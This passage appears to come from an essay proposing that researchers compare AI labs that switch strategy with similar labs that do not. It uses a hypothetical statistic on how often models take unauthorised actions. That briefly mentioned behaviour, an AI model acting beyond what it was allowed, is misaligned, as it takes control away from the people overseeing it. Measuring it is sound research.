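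Researchers could also follow labs that change course and compare them with similar labs that don't. Suppose a lab switches from augmentation to agents, and the share of runs in which its models take unauthorised actions falls from 12% to 9% over the next year. If the share at similar labs that didn't switch fell from 12% to 5%, the switching lab improved by four percentage points less. Thinking Machines Lab may already be such a case, and the first Inkling model is still available to test as a baseline.
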